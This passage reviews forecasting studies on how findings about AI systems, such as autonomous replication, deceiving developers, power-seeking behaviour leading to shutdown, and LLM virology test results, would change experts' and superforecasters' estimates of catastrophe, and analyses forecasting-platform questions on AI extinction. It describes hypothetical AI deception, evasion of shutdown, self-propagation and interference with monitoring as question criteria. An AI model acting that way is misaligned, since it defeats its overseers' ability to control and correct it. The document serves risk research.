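The concerned group's medians were 25% for catastrophe, 25% for the finding, and 25% for catastrophe given the finding. A single participant who gave all three of these estimates would have a VOI of zero on this question, yet the group's median VOI was 0.0032, and its median share of the maximum was 1.35%. Each person's VOI is positive whether the finding would raise or lower their estimate, so participants who would move in opposite directions can all have positive VOIs while the median conditional estimate stays at 25%.

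Yael's answers, for example, give a score of 1.35%, the same as the group's median. The finding would raise Yael's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by a third. It therefore matters to a typical concerned participant, although the group disagrees about what it would mean.

For the skeptics, the medians err in the opposite direction and overstate the VOI. A skeptic who gave the group's median answer to every question would put catastrophe at 0.1%, the finding at 1%, and catastrophe given the finding at 1%, for a VOI of about 0.000063, or 1.8% of the maximum. The group's actual median VOI was 0.00000076, about eighty times smaller. It belongs to Flint, who put catastrophe at 1.10%, the finding at 1%, and catastrophe given the finding at 1.30%. Flint's VOI is only about 0.003% of the maximum, so the group's median share of 0.90% must come from someone else.

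The tenfold rise likewise compares two medians and isn't a change that any particular skeptic reported. Flint's estimate would move by less than a fifth, and that of Blake, another skeptic, would go only from 0.20% to 0.22%. But several skeptics must have been prepared to raise a low estimate considerably, because a median of 1% means that at least half of those who answered would be at 1% or higher after the finding. Only two of the eleven were at that level when the project started, and three when it ended.

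The question therefore ranked eighth among the skeptics by median VOI, but second by median share of the maximum. To check how much the rankings depended on chance, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from their participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the medians each time. The question kept a relatively high rank among the concerned, but much of the skeptics' order looked like noise. This procedure can't correct for hand-picking the participants, so it doesn't show whether other experts would give similar answers.

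Skeptics' VOI was low partly because they thought the finding was so unlikely. Combining their conditional estimates with the concerned group's P(C) raises their median VOI from 0.00000076 to 0.000091, a factor of about 120. The concerned group should therefore expect skeptics to learn far more from this question than skeptics themselves expect to learn.

### Ten minutes and one hour

Concerned participants' median probability that the finding would occur, P(C), fell from 40% to 25% when they spent more time on the question. Two changes in wording should have raised it, because the ten-minute version mentioned only ARC Evals, while the longer one also allowed similar projects and ran to the last day of 2030. But the longer version also specified that evaluators had to demonstrate the abilities under realistic conditions, which may have made the finding look harder to achieve. Participants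 may also have read more of each other's arguments by then, so the effect of the extra thinking time can't be isolated from these other changes.

The skeptics still gave the finding a 1% chance, but their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if it occurred rose from 0.25% to 1%. If a skeptic's P(U) were 0.10%, the relative risk would rise from 2.5 to 10.

The ten-minute medians are also inconsistent with one another. The concerned group's estimates were 20% with the finding and 12% without it, both below the group's overall median of 25%. The skeptics' were 0.25% and 0.15%, both above their overall median of 0.10%. This can happen when medians come from different people, which is a good reason not to read the columns as a typical respondent's forecasts.

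In both versions, though, each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was higher with the finding than without it.

### How much disagreement it would remove

The researchers measured convergence by calculating VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. When they ranked the pairs by the share of disagreement that the one-hour question would remove, Blake and Yael were in the middle. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The last column shows the logarithmic measure of disagreement on which VOD is based.

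| | Blake's estimate of U | Yael's estimate of U | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| After the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Without the finding by the deadline | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The compromise between their probabilities for the finding is 22.17%. The expected disagreement is therefore

0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466

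which is 5.35% less than today's 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues also express the result as a fall in the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. That figure is 22.7 reduced by 5.35%, but the 5.35% applies to the logarithmic measure. Averaging the gaps themselves gives about 21.7 points, a fall of roughly one point. The correction is small, and it agrees with the "approximately 1 percentage point" in the study's abstract.

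Even this modest convergence depends on the compromise probability. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap remains 22.7 points, because Yael can't consistently expect their own estimate to fall on average and Blake's hardly moves. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap narrows to 20.9 points. So the two are expected to converge only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding.

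The same effect is larger for Flint and Riley, whose disagreement the question would reduce by 23%. Riley gave the finding a 55% chance and Flint gave it 1%, so the compromise probability is 10%. If the deadline passes without the finding, Riley's estimate of catastrophe falls from 30% to 23.9%, while Flint's stays at about 1.1%. The convergence is large because Riley expects the finding but the compromise probability is low.

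Rosenberg and colleagues therefore warn against imagining that the two sides would "meet in the middle". In both of these pairs, the finding would raise both estimates and widen the gap. Its absence would narrow the gap, mainly because several more years without these abilities would reassure the concerned participant. The researchers believe this reassurance is also the main reason the question brings the groups closer together overall.

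In another pair, a skeptic might go from 0.1% to 1% after the finding while a concerned participant stayed at 25%. The gap would shrink by less than one percentage point, but D would fall from 0.63 to 0.36, because the logarithmic measure gives great weight to a tenfold change in a small probability. A skeptic who became more worried would also move closer to someone like Zoe, who would become less worried. For many pairs the question would make no difference, and a few would end up further apart.

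Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the one about autonomous replication still clearly ranked first. The one-hour version would reduce disagreement the most for 33 of the 121 pairs, and the ten-minute version for another 16. The next-best question came first for only seven. For the median pair, the ten-minute version would remove 5.69% of the disagreement and the one-hour version 5.35%.

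These figures are conditional on this finding alone. A model that could copy itself and evade shutdown would probably appear alongside other worrying developments, such as AI systems that write and deploy new AI without permission. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for estimates conditional on several events together, so we can't tell from their results how much either group's forecasts would change if many of the findings occurred at once.

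## Interviews turned into question trees: deception and power-seeking

While the 2023 participants looked for cruxes by arguing with one another, McCaslin and colleagues collected indicators in one-on-one interviews, in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Some of the resulting questions concern what a developer or evaluator might discover about a model, for example that it had deceived people or tried to gain power.

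### From interview to question

Each interview took about an hour. After a short explanation of the method, the interviewee estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then brainstormed events that could happen by an earlier date and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for a second date and, if time allowed, a third. At first the interviewers used 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these dates didn't suit people who expected powerful AI soon, so they began letting interviewees choose.

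The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram where each event has a "yes" and a "no" branch and each path ends in an estimate of extinction risk. Most interviews followed only the path of increasingly alarming events. One interviewee's path began with a deployed AI system doing something bad or deceptive that a fault analysis does not attribute to a mistake. By 2040, technology companies would be paying over $1 billion for harms from misaligned AI, but the problem would not be bad enough to stop them deploying it. By 2050, the world economy would be growing enormously while people's wellbeing fell.

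On average, an event multiplied the interviewee's estimate by 1.89. The interviewers didn't ask how likely the events were, which they later considered a mistake. They noticed that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, despite the instruction to name events with at least a 10% chance.

The 24 interviews produced 75 questions. A team of question writers drafted criteria and looked for cases in which a question would resolve the wrong way. They also adjusted thresholds or dropped conditions when an answer seemed too close to certain. Such changes can make a question more informative, but they can also change its subject. For example, one interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life and society responding inadequately. The finished question leaves out the response, so it would resolve the same way whether society fixed the problem quickly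 or did nothing.

About fifteen of the 75 never received full criteria. One of these, which did not reach the main survey, would have been very close to a propensity evaluation. It came from an interviewee's suggestion that agents trained in ordinary ways might commonly take mildly power-seeking actions, such as giving deceptive answers or interfering with their operators.

### Screening and survey

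Forecasting all 75 questions carefully would have taken each person about 25 hours, so the researchers screened the questions first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each one. Five of the researchers' teammates and collaborators stood in for the concerned experts and ranked the questions as they thought the experts would.

Thirteen questions went into the main survey, eleven from the interviews and two from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The researchers chose most of the eleven because they scored highly in the screening, or because the two groups of screeners seemed to agree or disagree about them. To check whether the screening worked, they drew two of the eleven at random from the questions that both groups had placed in the bottom half.

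In July 2023, the same eight superforecasters answered all thirteen questions and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. The eleven experts had less time and each answered three or six randomly assigned questions, so only four to six experts answered each question. Seven superforecasters later rated ten more questions, two from the interviews and eight from forecasting platforms.

On average, the superforecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives the average answers to five questions. The letters in each code identify the interviewee, and the number gives the year. POM is VOI as a percentage of its maximum.

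| Event | Superforecasters: P(C) | Relative risk | POM | Experts: P(C) | Relative risk | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI (ZD30) | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down (ZA50) | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| Autonomous purchasing (EX30) | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
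| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |

Each group's relative risk is the average of its members' individual ratios, so multiplying it by the group's average estimate of extinction risk only roughly estimates what its members would believe after the event.

### What would count

The deception question can resolve "yes" by 2030 in three ways. In the first, an AI system from one of the top three labs does something its designers didn't intend, and a resulting inquiry reports that it "acted, or may have acted, deceptively" toward its developers or deployers. In the second, the unintended action causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that the system was "concealing its plan from human observers" or deceiving them about it. In the third, a top lab publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems engaged in "deceptive"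 behavior, "intentional misrepresentation" of its goals, or something equivalent.

McCaslin and colleagues say this question is about the aftermath of a costly incident, but the third way to satisfy it requires no incident or cost. A lab could publish a propensity evaluation result and call the behavior deceptive. The $10,000 threshold is also low, since the researchers note that an average non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer about $14,000. The experts may have given the question a 66% chance partly because so many events would count.

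The power-seeking question resolves "yes" if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it displays at least one of seven behaviors. One is that the system "takes steps to propagate itself" or tries to evade its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it. The others are acquiring a large amount of computing power, opening or taking over a bank account or crypto wallet, trying to manipulate people into acting for it, infiltrating the control system of infrastructure or a factory, acquiring or interfering with weapons, and hacking. The system must act autonomously, but the criteria don't specify whether acting on a user's instructions would count.

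This list overlaps considerably with the 2023 study's question about autonomous replication. The skeptics in that study gave a finding of autonomous replication a median probability of only 1%, while the eight superforecasters here, all of whom had taken part in the 2023 study, gave a power-seeking shutdown an average of 38%. The later deadline accounts for some of the difference. It is also much easier for a model to show one behavior than to demonstrate three abilities under realistic conditions. The easier finding would alarm the superforecasters less, with an average relative risk of 2.4, whereas the skeptics' medians for autonomous replication implied a tenfold rise in risk.

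Whether the question resolves "yes" also depends on what the developers do. It can still resolve "no" if a model seeks power and nobody notices, or if its developers notice but keep it running. The criteria count any attempt to disable the system, successful or not, so a routine shutdown and the beginning of a loss of control would both qualify.

The criteria for autonomous purchasing concern commercial use. They can be met if an executive at a company with at least $500 million in revenue says that AI systems do at least 40% of the company's purchasing autonomously, or if products that make complex purchasing decisions on their own reach a million users. An autonomy evaluation might test whether an AI system spends money without supervision, but these criteria don't require anyone to find that behavior dangerous or unwanted.

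The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from this question. Among the experts, it ranked second of the seven questions for 2030, although it was one of the two drawn at random from the bottom half of the screening. Only four experts answered it. Someone who shared the experts' average estimate of extinction and gave their average answers to this question would have a POM of about 11%, more than ten times the reported 0.98%. The relative risk of 1.6 therefore probably comes mainly from someone who thought the event unlikely but would become much more worried if it happened.

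The last question resolves "yes" if, by 2070, no AI system passes two tests of ability and two of alignment. The ability tests cover hard exam questions and programming. To pass the alignment tests, a system has to do well on the leading benchmarks, and the median AI safety researcher has to be at least 75% confident that it is "truly rather than deceptively aligned". A "yes" could therefore mean that powerful AI exists and is misaligned, that researchers can't tell whether it is aligned, or that no sufficiently capable AI exists.

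The two groups seem to have imagined different futures without aligned AGI. This was the only question that lowered the superforecasters' estimates on average, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. An expert who gave the average answers would instead go from 17% to about 25% without an aligned AGI, and to about 10% with one. Evidence that researchers had solved alignment and could verify it would therefore reassure the experts a great deal. Their average POM was 14.71%, the highest score in either group.

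### Findings people already expect

The relative risk for the deception question was 1.1 for the experts and 3.2 for the superforecasters. One reason for the difference is that the experts already thought such a finding likely, so their current estimates included most of its effect. The coherence bound limits relative risk to 1 / P(C), so someone who gives the finding a 66% chance can't consistently multiply their estimate by more than about 1.5 if it occurs. The limit is about 3.1 at 32% and 100 at 1%.

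Suppose an expert puts extinction at 17% and the deception finding at 66%, with a relative risk of 1.1. The finding would raise the expert's extinction estimate to 18.7%, and its absence would lower it to 13.7%. The absence would surprise the expert more, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the VOI. The limit doesn't fully explain the small rise, because the expert could consistently have gone up to 25.8%. The expert must also think deception by an AI system is nearly as likely in futures where humanity survives as in those where it doesn't.

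Despite the difference in relative risk, the groups' average POM scores for deception were close, at 0.98% and 0.85%. A positive finding would barely raise the experts' concern, but they would still learn about as large a share of what there is to know as the superforecasters would, and more of it would come from a negative finding. The power-seeking question follows the same pattern. If no developer had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050, the experts' risk estimates would fall to about 60% of their current level.

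The experts also expected to learn much less by 2030 than later. Their average POM was 0.63% for the 2030 questions and 5.9% for those with later deadlines (p = .043), a difference that remained when the researchers removed any single question or respondent. The experts gave both sets of events similar chances, 42% and 44% on average, so the difference arose because they would change their estimates more in response to the later events. Superforecasters' average POMs for the two sets were 1.2% and 1.5%, too close to suggest a real difference.

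### One answer in eight

In both groups, the 2030 question with the highest average POM was about "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems cut many people off from some ordinary part of life. The question resolves "yes" if AI systems meet any one of five conditions. They could keep at least 1% of a country's people from some of their money for a year, stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a democracy's national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. The other two conditions concern access to the internet and access to housing or jobs.

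These criteria don't require the AI to act against anyone's wishes. A government could meet them by using an obedient system to freeze its opponents' bank accounts. Some of the thresholds are also close to ordinary administration. The researchers note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. That is more than one account for every hundred residents, although some people may hold several accounts and the freezes may not have lasted a year.

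The superforecasters' average POM for this question, 3.55%, depends mostly on one person. This respondent put extinction at 0.1% and the event at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if it happened. The increase is a hundredfold, half of what these probabilities would allow. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%, because half of the respondent's probability of extinction lies in the few futures that include it. In base-10 logarithms:

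VOI = 0.005 × 0.159 + 0.995 × 0.000066 = 0.00086

The maximum at 0.1% is 0.00343, so the POM is 25%.

Without this answer, the average POM among the other seven is about 0.5%, and their average relative risk is about 1. Three of them wouldn't change their estimates at all, and one would lower theirs. The reported group average of 13.4 therefore comes from averaging one answer of 100 with seven close to 1. An individual who gave the event the average 16% chance could have a relative risk of at most about 6. The group average exceeds that limit only because the person who would change their estimate most also thought the event least likely.

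McCaslin and colleagues defend using means by arguing that one unusual answer in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That could be true here, but it is less convincing because the same respondent's POM for the same wording was 1.8% in the one-minute screening about two months earlier. The respondent's highest score in that screening was 43%, for a question about whether small groups could make extinction-level pathogens. It fell to 1.2% in the main survey, but the researchers had revised that question in between.

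Others also gave unstable answers. Across all the 2030 questions from the interviews, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick and careful POM scores was 0.03. In the screening, they all gave a score of zero to a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, but it ranked second in the main survey. For the later questions, the overall correlation was 0.99, probably because one person gave an extreme answer to the same question both times. On the other questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4. The averages for the two questions closest to evaluation findings changed less, from 1.32% to 0.98% for deception and from 1.71% to 1.59% for power-seeking, although some individuals' answers rose and others fell.

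The researchers also resampled the answers many times to see how often each question would outscore the others. Among the superforecasters' later questions, the one about power-seeking outscored the other question in 87% of its comparisons. That was a higher share than for the question with the highest average, which was about AI systems killing more than a million people. That question's average of 6.34% also came largely from one person.

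These single answers matter for one of the study's main conclusions, that superforecasters find concrete harms from AI especially informative. Their two highest-scoring questions are about concrete harms, but both rank that high because of one respondent. The next three are about deep learning revenue, power-seeking, and whether experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible. McCaslin and colleagues say that power-seeking doesn't clearly fit the pattern and that the differences between the groups could be noise.

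The experts' high score for administrative disempowerment was also partly due to one unusual answer, a 5% chance with a threefold increase, but most of the others rated the question well too. Their average relative risk was 1.9. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised that the experts were so sure such a warning would be bad news, when it might also frighten governments and companies into acting. The reader added that the most dangerous systems might be good at giving no warning, which makes any warning harder to interpret. The deception question has the same problem, because the answer can be "yes" only if someone catches the system.

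In its reply, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that there were few experts and suggested they might expect this harm to provoke little reaction or to be hard to reverse. It also noted that a question in the 2023 study about escalating incidents, with many deaths or heavy damage, had the opposite effect on the concerned group. That group, which included many of the same people, would have lowered its estimates, mostly because it expected society to respond. Whether a frightening event raises or lowers these people's estimates may depend on whether they think it is frightening enough to change policy.

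### Four findings at once

In early 2024, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters for something the 2023 study lacked, estimates conditional on several events together. They used four questions that had scored well:

- AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or another part of ordinary life by 2030 (administrative disempowerment).
- By 2030, a panel of experts considers extinction-level pathogens possible within 70 years, and enough of the panel think one could be made for under $5 million.
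- AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone in charge intending it, and the world's response does little to prevent a repetition.
- Developers try to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050.

Each event can happen or not, which gives sixteen combinations. Respondents estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and respondents could see the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied.

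The answers can't be calculated from the earlier ones. Multiplying the four separate relative risks (13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4) gives a factor of about 1,400, which would raise the probability of extinction from 0.25% to more than 350%. This is partly because a few people with extreme ratios raised the averages. The events also provide overlapping evidence, so someone who has just learned that AI systems killed a million people learns less from hearing that developers once had to shut down a power-seeking model.

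When respondents considered all the events together, the relative risk was 10.7 if all four occurred and 0.3 if none did. Their average answers implied a starting estimate of 0.94%, higher than in 2023 partly because two of the seven had since raised theirs. The probability of extinction would therefore rise to about 10% or fall to about 0.3%. Even if all four events occurred, including a million deaths, these superforecasters would on average be less worried than the experts already were.

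A simplified version of the tree has only the pathogen and mass-death questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would resolve "yes", in which case their average estimate would be 6.21%. If neither resolved "yes", the estimate would fall to about half its starting level.

These figures again depend heavily on a few people. One of the seven put extinction by then at 4.2%, which alone adds 0.6 percentage points to a simple average. The researchers also averaged the respondents' estimates before calculating the ratios, so people with higher estimates influence the 10.7 more than people near zero. The deception question was not among the four, and the experts didn't take this survey. The diagram published for the experts shows three questions in a row, but each question's effect is measured from the same starting estimate of 17%, so the effects can't be added along a path.

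### Comparison with popular questions

To find out whether the interviews were worth the effort, McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people trade on outcomes. They chose the ten mainly by number of participants. These include whether a language model will beat a top chess grandmaster, whether AI will be able to generate a full-length film on request, and whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems in aligning superintelligent AI.

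For questions resolving around 2030, the superforecasters rated the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The highest-scoring popular question, about OpenAI's announcement, scored 0.28%, and the chess and film questions scored almost zero.

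The respondent with the hundredfold increase accounts for part of this advantage. The rounded averages for individual questions give a ratio of about ten for 2030, and leaving out that one answer lowers it to between six and seven, which is still a clear advantage. The comparison also favors the interviews because the superforecasters' own screening had helped select most of the interview questions for high VOI, while the popular questions were selected for popularity. The two interview questions chosen at random from the bottom half were among the four that failed to beat every popular question, with scores of 0.26% and 0.02%. The average interview question might therefore score much lower than those in the survey.

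People who use forecasting platforms usually aren't looking for indicators of extinction, and may find a question about chess interesting for its own sake. McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 questions about AI from these platforms. Questions on harms or alignment were less common in this collection than among the interview questions, and only two concerned power-seeking or deceptive behavior. One of those two asked whether an AI would escape containment by 2029. The researchers have since posted four of their own questions on Metaculus, including the one on power-seeking.

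The ranking of individual questions is much less certain than the difference between the two sets. After correction for multiple comparisons, no question in the main survey scored significantly higher than any other in either group. The results therefore can't show that evidence of power-seeking would be more informative than evidence of deception.

The screening may also have discarded better questions than it kept. For 2030, the stand-ins' rankings correlated strongly and negatively with the scores the experts later gave. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the rejected 2030 questions might have scored better with these experts than the average question the experts saw.

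The superforecasters were also unusual, because they had just finished the 2023 study. That experience probably made their answers more considered, but forecasters without it might rate the same questions differently.

The experts rated only two of the popular questions. For one of them, whether a machine would match graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040, their average POM was 4.19%, higher than for power-seeking. The superforecasters' average for the same question was 0.14%. The ninefold advantage therefore reflects only the ratings of eight skeptical superforecasters, and the study has no equivalent figure for the experts.

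## Forecasting platforms and elicitations on benchmark results

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a series of questions on Metaculus that contains their ultimate question and four indicators: administrative disempowerment, rapid growth in deep learning revenue, an inadequate response to an AI catastrophe, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. Visitors can also forecast four conditional pairs, each linking one indicator to the ultimate question. The researchers hoped to compare the public's answers with those from their study.

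### How a conditional pair works

Metaculus builds each conditional pair from two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters estimate the probability of the child twice, first supposing that the parent resolves "yes" and then that it resolves "no". Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the half whose condition proved false and never scores it. The other half stays open until the child resolves, when Metaculus scores it as usual.

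In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing stayed below 5% and Alphabet's value fell below $1 trillion, only the 44% forecast would be scored.

Suppose a forecaster in the AI series gives extinction a 3% chance if developers shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 and a 1% chance if they don't. If a developer shuts one down in 2035, Metaculus annuls the 1% forecast, and the 3% forecast remains unresolved until 2100.

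The earlier studies left respondents to choose whether to treat an event as evidence or to isolate its effect. On Metaculus, forecasters do best by treating the parent event as evidence, because conditional forecasts are scored when that event has happened, and everything else true of that world can also affect the outcome.

### What the crowds have answered

The ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), had a median of 2% from 76 forecasters in late October 2025, with recent forecasts given more weight. In January 2025, its Metaculus page showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1% from 44 forecasters. If both January figures weight everyone equally, the upper half of forecasters averaged at least 37%. Public forecasters therefore seem to be divided in the same way as the studies' participants, though some of the high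 answers may not be serious.

The indicators attracted even fewer people. By October 2024, 12 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, with a median of 70%. By January 2025, 16 had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, putting the chance at 7.9%. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) had 29 forecasters and a forecast of 40%, which had moved 20 percentage points in a week. The fourth indicator, which assumes that AI has already killed more than a million people, had 34 forecasters and an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient.

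These are estimates of P(C), so they don't show how much the crowd would raise or lower its estimate of extinction if C happened. They do limit how far that estimate could rise for anyone who shares the medians. Someone who puts extinction at 2% and a power-seeking shutdown at 70% would contradict those estimates by putting extinction above 2.9% if the shutdown happens.

The trading site Manifold has a version with prices for both halves of each pair. The table gives May 2026 prices from Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*.

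| Indicator | Extinction if yes | Extinction if no |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking system shut down by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% |
| Response to an AI catastrophe is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

The differences are large, but apparently only two people had traded. The prices are also barely consistent with each other. An overall estimate has to lie between its two conditional ones, so the first row implies at least 13% and the third row at most 13%. Both hold only if the overall estimate is exactly 13%, the shutdown is impossible and the doubling is certain. (The last row omits futures without a catastrophe, so its two prices don't limit the overall estimate.) The 45% should not be read as a crowd's opinion of what power-seeking would mean.

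More people have answered a question with a broader condition, the arrival of AGI rather than an evaluation result. By October 2025, 142 forecasters had given a median probability of 2% on the question from will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* This forecast can't show which evaluation results would matter.

### Little reward for an honest answer

Even with thousands of participants, the scores would give them little reason to be accurate about extinction. Suppose a person believes its probability is p and reports r. Under the logarithmic score, the expected result is

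p × log(r) + (1 − p) × log(1 − r)

This is highest when r equals p, so forecasters normally score best by reporting what they believe. But nobody will be left to care about the score if humanity dies out, so the first term gives forecasters no incentive. Without it, the expression is highest at r = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who only wanted points would therefore enter the lowest number the site accepts.

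A market has the same problem, because nobody would be alive to collect on shares that pay out on extinction. Betting on survival earns little. If the price of extinction is 2%, a trader who is sure of survival can pay 98 cents today for a dollar in 2100, a return of about 0.03% a year. Almost any savings account would pay more, so traders have little incentive to bring down a price that is too high. Manifold's traders also use play money.

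Forecasters on Metaculus stake nothing, and a question series has a leaderboard but no prize pool or medals. People may still answer honestly out of curiosity or public spirit, but the score gives them little incentive to do so.

Conditional pairs weaken the reward further, because a forecaster who gives disempowerment an 8% chance sees a 92% chance that any work on the "if yes" half will go unscored. Annulment doesn't by itself encourage dishonesty, since an annulled forecast doesn't affect the forecaster's score.

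The pairs could still provide a useful check long before 2100. Once a parent question resolves, the half of the pair whose condition was met means the same as the ultimate question. Researchers could then compare the probability forecasters expected to give with the one they now give, ideally for the same people. For disempowerment, this will be possible by about 2030.

### Conditions taken from biology tests

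Researchers can reduce some of these problems by choosing a nearer outcome and a more exact condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. Twenty-seven of the experts specialized in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two.

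Participants considered thirteen possible LLM capabilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% unconditionally, and at 1.5% if an LLM achieved this result in the first quarter of 2026. Some other capabilities raised the median by about as much, and the superforecasters answered similarly.

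The participants also estimated how much safeguards would help. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, companies kept their leading models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

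Oddly, the experts' median forecast was higher for a model that does well on a troubleshooting test than for one that lets half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. The gap is small and may be noise. Alternatively, the experts may have treated a good test result by early 2026 as a sign of rapid AI progress in general, but the influenza scenario as evidence of only one ability.

### A condition met early

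Most participants didn't expect an LLM to match the top virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. LLMs had probably also achieved another of the capabilities in the survey, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate should now be about 1.5%. But forecasters surprised by a test result can also conclude that the test was easier, or less relevant to an attack, than they had thought. We can't tell from the original answers how much the surprise should change their risk estimate and how much it should change their view of the test.

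A later survey suggests that 1.5% did not become the usual estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts after August 2025. Their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although this definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This makes the 1.5% look doubtful as a prediction of what experts would think. It doesn't show that anyone failed to update as promised, because the two surveys' respondents were different mixes of people and some may not have known about o3's result.

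Parry and colleagues had a more direct measure of what LLMs could contribute. The nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. It randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet plus several LLMs, some without their biosecurity safeguards. The forecasters' median prediction was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group would complete all three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, only five people succeeded in the internet-only group and four in the LLM group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, LLMs of the same period could match expert virologists on a test without giving novices much measurable help in the laboratory.

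Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters knew the result when they answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change given how much most of them had overestimated the LLM group's success.

The forecasters would react more strongly to a positive result. If a 2026 repeat found that 25% of participants succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. But the median forecaster expected only 7% of the LLM group to succeed in 2026, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. By their own estimates, the 25% result is closer to a red flag than to an informative indicator.

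### What carries over to loss of control

The biology surveys support using a named test with a stated threshold. The VCT condition was much less open to dispute than the 2023 study's condition that a model can "successfully resist attempts to shut them down". This made it easy to tell when models had met the condition, and that forecasters had expected this to happen several years later than it did. Forecasts of when models will pass an autonomy evaluation could be wrong in the same way, although one case isn't enough to estimate by how much.

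Researchers can also check forecasts of a 2028 outcome sooner, but one year will provide little evidence about an event this rare. If no epidemic occurs, a forecaster who said 0.3% will outscore one who said 1.5% by only 0.005 under a base-10 logarithmic scoring rule.

The biology risk estimates don't transfer to loss of control. In the biology scenarios, a person uses the model or works in a laboratory, and the model only has to be capable. Loss of control also depends on the model's tendencies, which a troubleshooting test doesn't measure. Another difference is that epidemic forecasters can start from past outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

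The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is even harder to apply to loss of control. DNA suppliers can screen orders without the model's cooperation, but a system that resists control might interfere with the monitoring meant to contain it. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a safeguard will keep working after the dangerous capability appears. A comparable question would have to specify whether the safeguard had been tested against a model trying to defeat it.

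### From a solved task to one step of an attack

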